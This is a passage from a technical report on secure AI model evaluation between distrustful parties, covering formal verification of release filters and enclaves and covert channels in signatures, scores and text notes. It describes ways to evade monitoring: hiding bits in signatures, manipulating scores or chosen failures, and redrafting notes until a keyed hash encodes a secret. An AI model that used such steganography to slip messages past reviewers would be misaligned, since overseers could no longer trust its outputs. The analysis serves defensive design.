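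The auditor in a box proposal includes a public log of appeals for a similar reason. A party might submit slightly different versions of an appeal until one fools the model, and the log would show every rejected attempt. An honest party would usually have only an occasional correction on record. When an appeal succeeds, the model inside the enclave also writes a few words about what changed. Those words are another output, so rivals would have to restrict them as tightly as the note in the example record.

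Records can also help settle disputes. If one government accuses the other of receiving more than the agreed result, an outside arbiter with the log's public key could verify the complete list of recorded releases without trusting either side. The list would not cover information carried by timing or taken by breaking the hardware.

An arbiter might even be able to test a suspicious score by having it recomputed. With random choices switched off, the AppWorld agent made the same requests and gave the same answers in all 723 tasks, whether or not CORDE was logging them. If the parties had kept the model and the questions in encrypted form, the accusing side could write its own grading program and ask for a second run in the enclave. A difference between the two scores, such as 87.40 instead of 87.43, would need an explanation. A second run would not expose a model trained to answer certain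 questions wrongly, because it would give the same wrong answers and the scores would match.

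## How much of the release code can be proved correct

All four views depend on some piece of code being right, such as the filter at the exit, the compiler that checks labels, or the program that waits for the log before it sends anything. People who read or test such code can miss a fault, especially one that somebody planted. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, and having a machine check the proof. This suits rivals because they can rely on a proof that a sound checker accepts, even if a hostile developer wrote it.

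A release filter is a promising candidate for proof because it is small. Heiser (2026) estimates that mainstream operating systems, which have tens of millions of lines of code, contain thousands of faults, based on a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. By the same rule, a filter of 300 lines would contain fewer than one bug on average. However, the rule covers only accidental bugs, and a saboteur could compromise the filter with a single line.

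### From the agreed rule to the chip

Several steps separate the rule that the parties agree on in ordinary language from the binary that the chip runs, and a proof could miss any one of them.

| From | To | What can go wrong, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed rule | Formal specification | The parties meant the score to be the average grade, but the specification allows any number from 0.00 to 100.00 |
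| Formal specification | Source code | The filter checks the rounded score and then releases the original text |
| Source code | Compiled binary | The compiler drops a line that erases a secret from memory, because nothing reads that memory afterwards |
| Compiled binary | Kernel or enclave runtime | Another program in the enclave changes the record after the filter has checked it |
| Kernel or enclave runtime | Hardware model | The real chip does something that the model leaves out |

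The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a runtime is the supporting software a program needs while it runs. Verification projects have covered each step below the agreed rule, but mostly one or two at a time and on different machines.

### Comparing two runs

For the step from specification to source code, Murray and Ernst (2023), in *Assume but Verify*, start with a short program that collects secret numbers and prints their average once it has at least six. The numbers could be the grades of a model's answers. If tr is the list of inputs so far, the whole policy is one line:

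length(tr) ≥ 6 ⇝ sum(tr) / length(tr) is public

The condition for a release is on the left of the arrow, and the value that may leave is on the right. The program keeps a running count and a running sum, and then does this:

```
if count >= 6 then
  avg := sum / count
  assume avg is public
  print(avg)
```

To prove anything about secrecy, the verifier has to compare two runs that start with the same public data but different grades. "Avg is public" means that avg has the same value in both runs. The proof goes through the program and tracks what must be equal:

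1. The count is equal, because it goes up by one for every grade, whatever the grade is. The sum may differ.
2. Both runs therefore take the same branch at the test for six grades.
3. The print statement accepts only a public value. Without the assume line, the proof would fail here, because the grades might average 70 in one run and 90 in the other.
4. The assume line excludes all pairs of runs whose averages differ. In the remaining pairs the printed number is the same, so the proof succeeds.

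So far, this proves only that any difference an observer can see comes from the assume line. The programmer could have written that line without permission, so Murray and Ernst add a *policy audit*. The verifier must show that whenever the program reaches the line, count is the number of inputs, sum is their total, and there are at least six inputs. The audit would fail if the programmer typed 5 instead of 6. It would also fail if the program overwrote the sum with part of a test question, which is the attack delimited release was designed to stop.

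The verifier, Verdeca, does all this with symbols, so one proof covers every possible set of grades. It turns each step into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, a program that searches for values that make the formula false.

Checking each release against a list can miss leaks. *VERONICA* (Schoepe, Murray and Sabelfeld, 2020), an earlier method for programs that do several things at once, gives the example of a policy that allows the release of a person's day and month of birth but not the year. A program releases the day if the person was born after 2000, and otherwise the month. A simple encoding of the policy accepts this program because both releases are on the list, but an observer who can tell which one was released learns whether the person was born after 2000. Schoepe and colleagues prove that their method limits leaks to the listed information if the program never branches on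 a secret that must stay inside. Murray and Ernst forbid branching on secrets altogether, which also stops the program's running time from depending on them.

Of the programs that Murray and Ernst verified, an auction server is the most like a release filter. Bids are secret, and the policy allows only the highest bid to be released, and only after the auction has closed. The proof covers the code that compares the bids and announces the winner. It assumes that another 79 lines are correct, including those that read from the network, write the log and print the result. A release filter would have similar lines, and a bug in the code that sends the record could break the output rules even if the verified code is correct.

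Verdeca also has two limits that affect how the parties should write a filter. It treats whole numbers as if they had no maximum size, so somebody has to check separately that a large sum can't overflow. It doesn't handle decimal arithmetic either, which is another reason to store the score as a whole number of hundredths.

### Checking the binary

Those proofs are about C source code, so they still depend on the compiler. Another approach is to analyse the binary directly.

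*Moat* (Sinha, Rajamani and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool that looks for any way a secret in an Intel enclave could end up in memory outside it. The tool assumes that a hostile operator can change all of that outside memory after every instruction. The paper describes such a flaw in a program that handles one-time bank passwords. The enclave copies an encrypted message to outside memory, but it also reads the message's length from outside memory. An operator who increases the length gets whatever lies next to the message, possibly including secrets.

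Moat compares two runs with different secrets and requires everything the operator sees to be the same, except for outputs the programmer has marked as declassified. In the paper's examples, those outputs are mostly encrypted or signed messages that a separate tool has already found safe. In a release filter, the marked output would be the record, and Moat would accept it whatever it contained. Moat could show that nothing leaks outside the record, but the parties would need another proof that the record's contents follow the agreed rules.

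Moat tracks every secret through the whole program and can't handle more than a few hundred instructions. A later tool, /CONFIDENTIAL, checks the simpler property that the program can write data outside the enclave only by calling one particular routine. Sinha, Costa and colleagues (2016) call this *information release confinement* in *A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions*. For a release filter to work, all the other code in the enclave must have this property.

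The tool treats all of the application's memory as secret, so the programmer doesn't have to label secret data. A special compiler inserts checks before the program writes to memory or jumps to a computed address. The verifier then proves from the binary that these checks prevent any write outside the enclave or to the sending routine's private data. The compiler doesn't have to be trusted, because a binary with missing checks fails the proof. The checks slow programs down by about 15% on average.

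In tests on six programs, the verifier proved about 24,000 conditions, ran out of time on 45 and raised four false alarms. That would be an excellent result for a tool that looks for accidental bugs, but when the parties are rivals, somebody might have hidden a leak at any unproved condition, so a strict enclave would have to reject any program that has one. Only one of the six, a fluid simulation, passed completely, after about three hours. Most of the timeouts were in a few very long procedures, which the programmers could probably have rewritten to make them easier to prove.

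The sending routine needs a separate proof, which the /CONFIDENTIAL project left for later. There, the routine has to encrypt everything properly because the recipient is a trusted partner. The recipient in an evaluation is the rival, so the routine would also have to act as the release filter.

### The layers underneath

Even a perfect filter can't be relied on if other software can change its memory. In a protected virtual machine, the kernel is supposed to prevent that. The most thoroughly verified kernel is seL4. Its original proof covered 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C and left out the 1,200 lines that start the machine. Two of the most serious flaws the WhatsApp auditors found were also in startup, so rivals would want a proof of that part too.

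Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that the proofs now extend from the C code to the compiled binary on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler. seL4 has also announced a finished proof for 64-bit Arm that the kernel stops an application from learning information without authorisation. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that this kind of proof covers what the kernel stores but not timing. seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports no violation of any proved property since 2009. However, both evaluation pilots ran on servers with Intel or AMD processors, where the proofs don't extend to the binary.

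Few cloud companies would replace Linux with seL4, so Li, Li and colleagues tried to keep Linux and verify less code in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021). They split KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, into a small core and a large set of services that don't have to be trusted. They then proved that the core alone keeps each virtual machine's data secret and intact. Murray and Ernst put the verified hypervisor at 3,800 lines.

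A hypervisor has to release some information on purpose, which would break an ordinary proof of noninterference. The KVM team changed the model so that what Li calls a data oracle replaces anything the hypervisor is allowed to reveal with harmless data. The usual proof then works. But Murray and Ernst point out that the policy is then part of an altered model rather than stated separately. That would make it harder for a rival to review.

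*Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) applies verification to the enclave mechanism itself. Intel built its first enclaves into the processor, where customers can't inspect the design or fix it quickly. Komodo leaves only a few jobs to the hardware, such as isolating memory and attesting to the software that starts. A small verified program, the monitor, creates, measures, starts and stops the enclaves.

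The main theorem again compares two runs. If two machines look the same to an observer before a call to the monitor, they must look the same to it afterwards. This gives secrecy when the observer is a hostile operating system working with a malicious enclave. It also gives integrity when the observer is a trusted enclave, because nothing outside that enclave can affect the contents of its memory. Four narrow exceptions cover what an enclave has to reveal, including the number it returns when it finishes. On the prototype's processor that number has 32 bits, just enough for the four-byte record described earlier.

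The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap hobby computer without the necessary memory protection, and Ferraiuolo and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype offers no practical security. The monitor and its enclaves can use only one processor core. Komodo is good evidence that a few people can verify such a program, but it could not run a large language model.

The chain of proofs rests on a model of the chip. In *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017) described an ideal enclave platform and proved that outsiders can't alter an enclave's execution, learn its secrets or fake its measurement. They also showed that a model of MIT's Sanctum processor behaves like this ideal platform, even against an attacker who watches the processor's cache and the tables that map its memory. Their model of Intel's SGX does so only against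 the weakest attacker, who can't watch either.

Subramanyan and colleagues worked from Intel's published manual, so their proof applies to the chip as Intel describes it. Their models also leave out memory encryption and the cryptography of attestation, and assume a single processor core. A rival state would worry particularly about attacks on those parts, and a proof about the filter cannot make up for a wrong assumption about them.

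Verification is also difficult when a machine is designed from scratch with proofs in mind. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues originally wanted to verify all the critical system services of their label-tracking computer, but found this too ambitious. Their proof covers only a simplified machine that does one thing at a time.

### Proofs about code the other side can't read

An evaluator may want to hide its grading code, and a developer may want to hide its inference code. Proofs can help because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. George Necula and Peter Lee relied on this in the 1990s when they developed *proof-carrying code*. The supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it follows an agreed policy, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. One of their first examples was a packet filter, a small program that an operating system runs on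 network traffic for an untrusted user.

In the original scheme, the recipient has the program. With an enclave, the recipient doesn't need to see it:

1. Both parties read and approve a policy and a proof checker, and the enclave's measurement covers both.
2. The code's owner compiles it, writes a proof about the binary, and sends both to the enclave in encrypted form.
3. The checker works out what must be true for this binary to follow the policy, and confirms that the proof establishes it.
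4. The enclave runs the code if the check succeeds and discards it otherwise.

The other party learns only whether the hidden program passed. It has to trust the policy and the checker, but not the compiler or the author. A proof of confinement would have shown that the unread code in the Google pilot could send AVERI's questions out only through an agreed exit, even if AVERI learned nothing about how the code worked.

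The /CONFIDENTIAL verifier could already do part of this job, because it needs only a binary. But it runs Z3 to search for a proof each time, which would add a large, complicated program to the trusted computing base. Murray and Ernst also use Z3 and have to assume that it has no bug that would let a false proof through. They have more confidence in Isabelle, which checked their general theorems, because its small core verifies every step. Rivals would do better with a checker built like Isabelle. The owner could then search for the proof on its own machines for as long as necessary, and only the small checker would have to run in the enclave.

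### What a proof costs

The projects proved different things, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Project | Code covered | Property proved | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, original proof | 7,500 lines of C | the kernel does what its specification says | about 25 person-years, including design; 200,000 lines of proof |
| Moat | 147 to 575 instructions per program | secrets leave only in marked outputs | 2 to 9 labels and 3 to 55 seconds of computing per program |
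| /CONFIDENTIAL | 14 to 155 kilobytes per program | output leaves only through one routine | no labels; under 20 seconds for almost every condition |
| Komodo | 2,710 lines | enclaves stay secret and intact, with four exceptions | about 2 person-years; 18,655 lines of proof |
| Auction server | 187 lines of C | only the winning bid leaves, after the close | about 3 person-weeks; about 800 lines of proof |

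These figures work out to about 300 verified lines per person-year for seL4, 1,400 for Komodo and 3,000 for the auction server. Part of the increase comes from better tools, and part from the easier task, since an auction server doesn't have to manage memory or handle interrupts. A release filter is closer to the auction server, so even at the 2023 rate, a few weeks of skilled work would probably be enough to verify one. That would cost very little compared with an international agreement or a frontier model.

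Moat and /CONFIDENTIAL search for their proofs automatically, but the other three projects needed people to write the proofs or the annotations that guide the verifier. AI models can now write long machine-checked proofs, both in Lean, a proof language popular with mathematicians, and in languages made for verifying software, such as Dafny, which Komodo used, and Verus, which checks Rust programs. None of the figures in the table includes this help, so they probably overstate the work needed today, though we can't tell from them by how much. AI help would save a few weeks on a small filter, but it could save far more on kernels and hypervisors, whose proofs run to hundreds of thousands of lines and need constant maintenance. The seL4 proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines, and the project accepts no code change until the proofs pass again.

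Writing proofs is also an unusually safe job to give to an AI system, because the checker rejects mistakes whoever makes them. The main risk is a hidden assumption. Anything can be proved from a false statement, so one false assumption can make the checker accept a program that leaks everything. In Murray and Ernst's method, the permitted releases are also written as assume lines, so a bad one would look like the others. The parties should have the checker list every assumption and reject any that they haven't both approved.

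AI helps less with the work that comes before the proof. Komodo's developers repeatedly changed their basic definitions to make the proofs manageable. For example, Z3 slowed down so much when reasoning about whether an address was a multiple of four that they hid the definition from it and supplied a few proved facts instead. An AI system could try such changes faster than people. But if a change alters what the theorem means, both parties have to review the theorem again.

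### Somebody still has to read the specification

A proof shows that code matches its specification, so the specification must also be right. It can be longer than the code. Komodo's specification has 4,446 lines, while the program has 2,710. Only 175 lines of the specification state the secrecy and integrity properties. The rest include a model of the Arm processor, definitions of the cryptography, and a description of what each call to the monitor should do. A mistake in any of these could make the theorem true but useless.

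Rivals could share some of this reading with everyone else, because the same processor model works for every program on that processor. After years of public use, the model is also less likely to contain a planted error than something one party wrote recently. The rivals would still have to read the output rule themselves. The rule for averaging six grades is one line, and the auction's policy is not much longer.

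Even short policies can leave things out. Murray and Ernst extended the auction with a reserve price, a secret minimum below which the seller won't sell. If no bid reaches it, the server announces no winner, and every bidder learns that all the bids were too low. The original policy permitted releasing only the winning bid, so they had to add permission to release whether any bid had met the reserve. The change took four person-days. In this case the verifier would have rejected a program that made the extra release without permission, but it could not have checked whether the release was acceptable to the seller.

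The seL4 project warns that its proofs may not cover all the behaviour users expect from the kernel. As a precaution, each party can write a few programs that ought to fail, such as one that overwrites the grades or releases a score too early, and confirm that the verifier rejects them. Nuclear inspectors test their boxes on known sources for the same reason.

### The engine behind the filter

The filter may have a few hundred lines, but the AI evaluation that produces the record it checks runs on a much larger system, which includes an inference engine, graphics processor drivers and usually a full Linux kernel. Proving all of that correct would be a far bigger job than any in the table, and the engine and drivers change often.

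To limit what leaves the enclave, the parties need to prove only that the filter is correct and that no output can bypass it. They don't need to prove that the engine works, because a faulty or malicious engine could then only choose among the permitted records.

The difficult part is proving that nothing can bypass the filter. The hardware doesn't stop code inside an enclave from writing to memory that outsiders can read. Komodo's proof allows an enclave to write to memory it shares with the operating system, and Ferraiuolo and colleagues expect correct code not to put secrets there. A graphics driver that runs with the kernel's privileges could do the same in a protected virtual machine. If the developer owns the machine, as Google did in the August pilot, a bug planted in the driver could copy the evaluator's questions to the developer while the verified filter released a valid score.

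A /CONFIDENTIAL proof would rule this out for an ordinary program, but the largest program in its tests was 155 kilobytes, and the tool can't analyze graphics processor instructions. A more realistic design would put a small verified layer underneath the Linux kernel, as the KVM team did, and give that layer alone control over the memory shared with the outside. The layer would also have to control which memory the graphics processor can reach, because the graphics processor can read and write memory without going through the main processor. Whether a protected virtual machine can enforce this depends on the chip, so the filter's proof would again depend on the hardware.

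If no such layer is available, the parties can choose a host who gains nothing from a leak. In a data centre that both sides trust, a driver that writes the questions into shared memory reveals them to the host but not to the rival. The parties would then have to make sure the host doesn't pass them on, which depends more on inspections and physical security than on mathematical proof.

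## Whether a permitted field can carry a hidden message

A filter can release exactly the record the parties agreed on and still pass information they never agreed to share to a recipient who knows how to read it. This problem long predates enclaves. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could give private data to someone else's program and be sure that the program leaked nothing to its owner. He called this the *confinement problem* and listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak data.

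Lampson identified the bill as one way a program could leak a customer's data. The program's owner has to receive a bill for the work, and the program can encode the data in the amount. Restricting the form of bills reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. Lampson also saw that a leak is hard to prove afterwards because it usually leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly gives the customer wrong results to complain about.

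His remedy, *masking*, is to let the customer calculate the bill from a price list the owner publishes. The owner may refuse the job, but the program cannot influence the amount. This works because the amount depends only on things the customer knows. Nobody can work out a test score in advance, however, because it depends on one side's model and the other side's questions.

### A thousand silos

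Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, met the same problem in arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets needed signed messages that they could verify and the Americans could not forge.

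ScienceBlogs (2018) retells a longer account that Simmons published in 1996. Trucks would keep moving 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, sometimes carrying only a dummy. A sealed unit in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, and a Soviet-designed cryptographic module would authenticate the result. The Soviets could query all the units and would expect no more than 100 to report a missile.

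Each answer had one permitted field with two possible values. Simmons noticed that the Soviet module could hide more information in the authentication. Ten extra bits would be enough to identify one of the 1,000 silos, as the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* points out, and the Soviets could then have aimed at only 100 of them. Even a few bits per answer might have been enough, because a sensor could have revealed its location over many answers, as Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues note in *The Newton Channel*.

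The experts had already approved the protocol when Simmons saw it. The National Security Agency accepted that his attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the system, which Simmons attributed to its cost. ScienceBlogs links the plan to SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, but one of its readers doubted that the treaty reduced Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with a later missile, the MX. The 1998 summary doesn't name a treaty.

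*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the simplest form of the trick. The host country has a key that decrypts every answer, so it can check that the answer contains only the agreed message. But suppose each message can be encrypted as either of two ciphertexts that both decrypt to it. The module sends one of them for a hidden 0 and the other for a hidden 1. The host decrypts the ciphertext, finds the message it expected, and forwards the ciphertext to the recipient, who can tell the hidden bit from which of the two was sent.

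Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*. He had presented it in 1983 as the *prisoners' problem*, in which two prisoners have to plan an escape through letters that a warden reads and delivers. Like the warden, a release filter can miss a hidden message if it checks only what the text openly says.

### Three places to hide a message

In an evaluation, hidden content can come from spare room in the format, from random choices, or from the permitted value itself.

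| Where the message hides | Example | What a proof can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Spare room in the format | writing 87.43 as 87.430 | all of it, if each record has exactly one encoding |
| Random choices | picking one of many valid signatures | all of it, if each record also has exactly one valid signature |
| Influence over the value | changing a score of 87.43 to 87.61 | only messages larger than the field's capacity |

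Hidden messages are easiest to prevent in the format. A canonical encoding allows only one way to encode each value, so a program cannot hide a message in its choice of encoding. EverParse can prove this property for the parsers it generates.

That proof covers only the bytes the format describes. A record normally leaves with a signature attached and travels over an encrypted connection, and both add bytes of their own.

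### Hiding data in a signature

Many signature schemes need a fresh random number for every signature. ElGamal, the scheme that Simmons used in his 1985 paper, is a good example because its arithmetic is short. The public values are a prime p, a number g, and g^x mod p, where x is the secret signing key and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. To sign a message M, the signer picks a random k and computes

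r = g^k mod p

s = (M − x·r) / k mod (p − 1)

The signature is the pair (r, s). Any k that shares no factor with p − 1 gives a valid signature, so a dishonest signer can use the hidden message as k. Take p = 23, g = 5 and x = 6. To sign the message 13 and hide the number 7, the signer sets k = 7. Then r = 5^7 mod 23 = 17. The signer next computes 13 − 6 × 17 = −89, which is 21 mod 22, and divides by k to get s = 21 / 7 = 3. The signature (17, 3) passes the ordinary check. A recipient who knows x repeats the subtraction, gets 21, divides by s, and recovers 7.

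Real signatures use numbers hundreds of digits long, so they have far more room for a hidden message. By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. The four-byte record with a verdict, a tier and a score carries at most 16.6 bits, so its signature could leak more than ten times as much.

This version requires the recipient to know the signing key. An honest enclave creates that key itself and keeps it secret, but a dishonest program could derive it from a number the rival already has. In a slower method that doesn't reveal the key, the signer tries different values of k until an agreed part of r matches the hidden message. Anderson and colleagues put the capacity at roughly the binary logarithm of the number of tries, so 10 bits take about a thousand tries and 20 bits about a million. A server could make a million tries in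 minutes.

The details of a scheme can change these figures a great deal. In 1991 the US government proposed a relative of ElGamal, the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), as its standard. Simmons (1994), in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*, called it "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date". Some people suspected that its designers had intended this. Anderson and colleagues then found another channel in ElGamal. ElGamal does its arithmetic in several groups of numbers at once, so a signer can reveal the key in one group and use that group for hidden messages, while keeping the key secret in the others. DSA doesn't have this channel because it works in a single group of prime size, and they concluded that its design minimises the hidden capacity. Experts had studied ElGamal for about a decade before anyone described this channel, so checking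 a scheme against a list of known channels gives only weak assurance that it has no others.

### What current enclaves sign with

Intel's and AMD's processors sign their attestation reports with ECDSA, a version of DSA that uses elliptic curves. It too needs a secret number k for each signature, and many different signatures on the same report are valid. An implementation can compute k from the key and the message instead of choosing it at random, but the recipient can't tell from the signature which method was used. Even for a fixed k, both (r, s) and (r, −s) are valid signatures, so the choice between them can carry one hidden bit unless the output rule allows only one of them.

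Somebody would have to corrupt the part of the chip that signs attestation reports to use this channel in one, and the parties already trust the chip maker to secure that part. They can still reduce their exposure by requesting the report before the enclave receives any secrets. Some designs request and publish a fresh report at the end of each run, when the enclave holds both sides' secrets, and that timing seems wrong for two states that distrust each other.

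Timing also matters for the enclave's own keys. A dishonest program could leak secret bits by generating key pairs until one of the public keys began with those bits. It can't do this if it has to create all its keys before the secrets are loaded. The encrypted connection also uses random values, and *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) recounts an earlier finding that somebody who substitutes the program can subvert any randomised encryption scheme that keeps no memory between messages. A counter that goes up by one each time is safer than a random starting value.

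### Taking the choice away

*Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a completely deterministic signature scheme such as RSA. Some versions of RSA add random padding, so the parties would have to specify one that doesn't. Reducing the randomness is not enough. Ateniese and colleagues showed that an attacker can subvert a broad class of signature schemes and extract the signing key even if each signature uses only one random bit. They judged that the signatures in common use for web certificates and secure connections in 2015 were all vulnerable.

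Computing k from the message doesn't solve the problem either, since a corrupted program can ignore the formula without anyone outside noticing. A *unique* signature scheme helps because each message has only one signature that verifies under the public key, so a signer that departs from the correct signature can only produce an invalid one. Ateniese and colleagues prove that such a scheme stays secure against any corrupted signer whose signatures always pass the check.

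An invalid signature can also leak information. A program might work correctly until it has to sign one particular record, then output the secret key in place of the signature. Rivals can prevent this with a small checker outside the enclave that verifies each signature and forwards only valid ones.

Such a checker is a simple case of a *cryptographic reverse firewall*. A reverse firewall protects the owner's secrets from the owner's own computer, which somebody may have tampered with, whereas an ordinary firewall protects the computer from the outside world. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, require that it not break the protocol when the computer is untampered, that it preserve the protocol's security when the computer has been tampered with, and that it stop the computer from leaking anything through its messages.

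If a signature scheme allows many valid signatures for the same message, the firewall can sometimes replace the one it receives with another valid one chosen at random, which removes anything the program encoded in its choice. This requires a scheme that lets anyone re-randomise a signature using only public information, and ECDSA offers no general way to do that.

The arrangement suits two governments that distrust each other. The firewall holds no secrets, so a corrupt one can reveal only the messages that pass through it. Firewalls can also be chained, and Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz require security to hold if just one of them works, so each government could build its own without relying on the other's assurances. An early paper, Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed a provably leak-free way to authenticate messages and discussed treaty verification as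 a use. Work continues on newer protocols, including secure messaging in *Guarding the Signal* (2025).

Ateniese and colleagues also prove that a firewall for signatures must shut down permanently after the first invalid one. Otherwise, the corrupted program could send one bit per run by choosing whether to produce a valid signature. With weekly runs, this would be 52 bits a year. With the shutdown rule, the program can choose only which week to fail, or not to fail at all, which gives 53 possible outcomes, or 5.7 bits. However, a single accidental fault also ends the series until both parties agree to restart it.

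If each record has only one encoding and one signature, there are exactly as many possible output messages as records the rule allows, so any hidden message has to be in the records' values.

### When the score is the message

Suppose an honest run would give the verdict "pass", tier 4 and a score of 87.43. The evaluator's grading code runs in the enclave and can read that the model has 61 layers, which the developer keeps secret. The code instead reports a score of 87.61, and the evaluator, who knows to look at the last two digits, learns the number of layers.

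The filter receives the score as 8,761 hundredths. That lies between 0 and 10,000, so it writes the four bytes 1, 4, 34 and 57. The honest record would have been 1, 4, 34 and 39. Every proof about the filter still holds:

- The record is valid and has exactly one encoding.
- Two runs in which the grading code supplies the same record produce the same output, so the filter adds no information of its own.
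- Nothing left the enclave except the record.

None of these statements can be about the number of layers, because the filter never receives that number in a form it could recognise.

A stricter rule would have the filter compute the average itself from 500 separate grades between 0 and 100. The grading code could still raise 90 of the grades by one point each. The filter's average would then be 0.18 (90/500) too high, even though the filter computed it correctly from the grades it received.

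The code can send any of 100 messages, or 6.6 bits, by choosing the score's last two digits, without moving the score by more than half a point. If the score doesn't have to be accurate, the code can send 13.3 bits, the most the field can carry under any encoding.

Even six bits can do harm, as Anderson and colleagues warn that narrow channels can leak cryptographic keys and other compact secrets. A program that could read a 128-bit decryption key and set two digits of the score could send the whole key in 20 runs. If the program's owner had kept a copy of the encrypted test questions, the owner could then read all of them. The parties should therefore use a new key for each run and keep keys out of reach of any code that they haven't both approved.

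The evaluated model has less control than the grading code, but it can be made to fail chosen questions. Say a developer wants to know how much of a 500-question test concerns a particular pathogen. It submits two versions of its model, identical except that the second refuses every question about the pathogen. With random choices switched off, the first scores 87.40 and the second 85.00. The 2.4-point difference is 12 questions, so the test has at least 12 about the pathogen. A well-trained model should also refuse such questions, so the evaluator would have trouble calling the second version a trick.

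### Rounding and noise

Rounding the score to a whole number removes the two decimal digits that the grading code used to hide a message. The code can still send a bit by pushing the score across a rounding boundary. It could raise 87.43 to 87.50 so that the filter releases 88 instead of 87, with odd and even numbers standing for 1 and 0. But changing the score by up to half a point now conveys only one bit, compared with 6.6 before rounding. Wider steps require larger changes. If the filter releases only a pass or fail and the pass mark is 70, the code would have to lower this model's score by more than 17 points to change the result, which the developer would probably notice.

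The lost digits were of little use to an honest reader. If the 500 questions are a sample from a larger subject and the model gets 87% of them right, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 1.5 points. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take more than ten million questions. Whole numbers are already finer than such a test can support. The hundredths do matter for comparing two runs on the same questions, and the developer also used such a comparison to count the pathogen questions.

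The filter could add random noise instead. Lampson pointed out that noise slows a hidden channel without closing it, because the sender can choose an encoding that gets through reliably however weak the signal is. Suppose the filter adds a random number of hundredths, from −50 to +49, to the score field and releases the sum. The last two digits are now random, but a sender who uses only whole-number scores from 0 to 100 can still send 101 distinct messages, since no two of them can lead to the same released value. That is 6.7 bits, the same as for a score rounded to a whole number, and a short calculation shows that no other encoding carries more.

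Noise helps near a boundary, because a tiny change in the value is no longer certain to change the result. Unlike rounding, though, noise can be reduced by repeating the test. The average of 100 runs is ten times less noisy than one run, so the parties need a firm limit on repeats.

Whoever controls the random numbers used for the noise can hide a message in it. To prevent this, each party can submit a secret random number from 0 to 99 before the run. The filter adds the two, keeps the last two digits, and subtracts 50. The result is unpredictable as long as one party chose honestly, and neither can remove the noise later without the other's number. Rounding still looks like the better choice for rivals, because it needs no random numbers and they can check it on every possible score.

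### Who gets to shape the value

Letting only agreed code compute the score deals with the dishonest grader directly. This resembles Lampson's suggestion that a trusted intermediary could calculate the bill from a published formula. If the test is multiple-choice, the agreed code can compare each answer with a key and count the matches, so the evaluator's own code plays no part in grading. Essays and computer programs are harder to grade by a fixed formula, so the parties may have to use a language model with public weights, whose judgement one side could try to manipulate.

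The evaluator can still send itself a message through its choice of questions. If it wants to know which of six questions the model answers correctly, but the rule allows only a total score, it can put the first question in the test once, the second twice, the third four times, and so on up to 32 copies of the sixth, for 63 questions in all. If the model then scores 41, the evaluator knows that the model answered the first, fourth and sixth questions correctly and the other three wrongly, because 1 + 8 + 32 is the only combination of those counts that adds up to 41.

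Each question is worth about 1.6 points, so the hidden message gets through even when the filter rounds to whole numbers. The agreed code correctly averaged accurate grades. It could reject exact duplicate questions, but the evaluator could reword each copy, and it would be hard to write a program that recognises every rewording.

The parties can make such tricks harder by limiting when and how each side influences the result. Both should commit to their inputs before learning anything about the other's, so that neither can adjust its own in response. The evaluator could submit 5,000 questions and let the enclave draw 500 using random numbers from both sides. The evaluator then couldn't plan how many of the 32 copies would be drawn. Lampson's first rule for a confined program was that it must keep no information between calls. In an evaluation, that means restarting the model for every question,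 so that it can't count its answers and steer towards a particular total. It could still follow a fixed rule, such as refusing every question about one pathogen.

Robust declassification, which forbids steering what gets released, can't remove that kind of influence either, because the score has to depend on the model and the questions.

### Messages in ordinary English

The note is harder to protect than the score, because hundreds of different notes could reasonably describe the same result. The mathematical theory of *steganography*, which is hiding a message so that nobody suspects there is one, explains the difficulty a reviewer faces.

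Let P(x) be the probability that an honest program writes the note x, and Q(x) the probability that a program with something to hide writes it. A standard measure of how far apart the two are is the *relative entropy*:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log2( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over every possible note and is zero only if P and Q are identical. In that case, no test can do better than chance. A reviewer who rejects 1% of honest notes will reject exactly 1% of the notes with a hidden message, however much time or computing power the reviewer has. If D is small but not zero, the reviewer has a slight advantage, which grows as notes accumulate.

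A sender can get very close to zero with a fairly simple method:

1. The sender and the recipient share a secret key in advance.
2. The sender's program writes a draft of the note just as an honest program would.
3. It computes a hash of the draft together with the key and looks at the first four bits.
4. If they match the four bits it wants to send, it releases the draft. If not, it writes another.

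The recipient computes the same hash and reads off the bits. Four bits take 16 drafts on average. Every released note is one that an honest program might have written, and without the key the choice among drafts looks random. Hiding 12 bits takes about 48 draft sentences if the program hides four bits in each of three sentences, but about 4,096 drafts if it redrafts the whole note each time. Cryptographers have proved that undetectable schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

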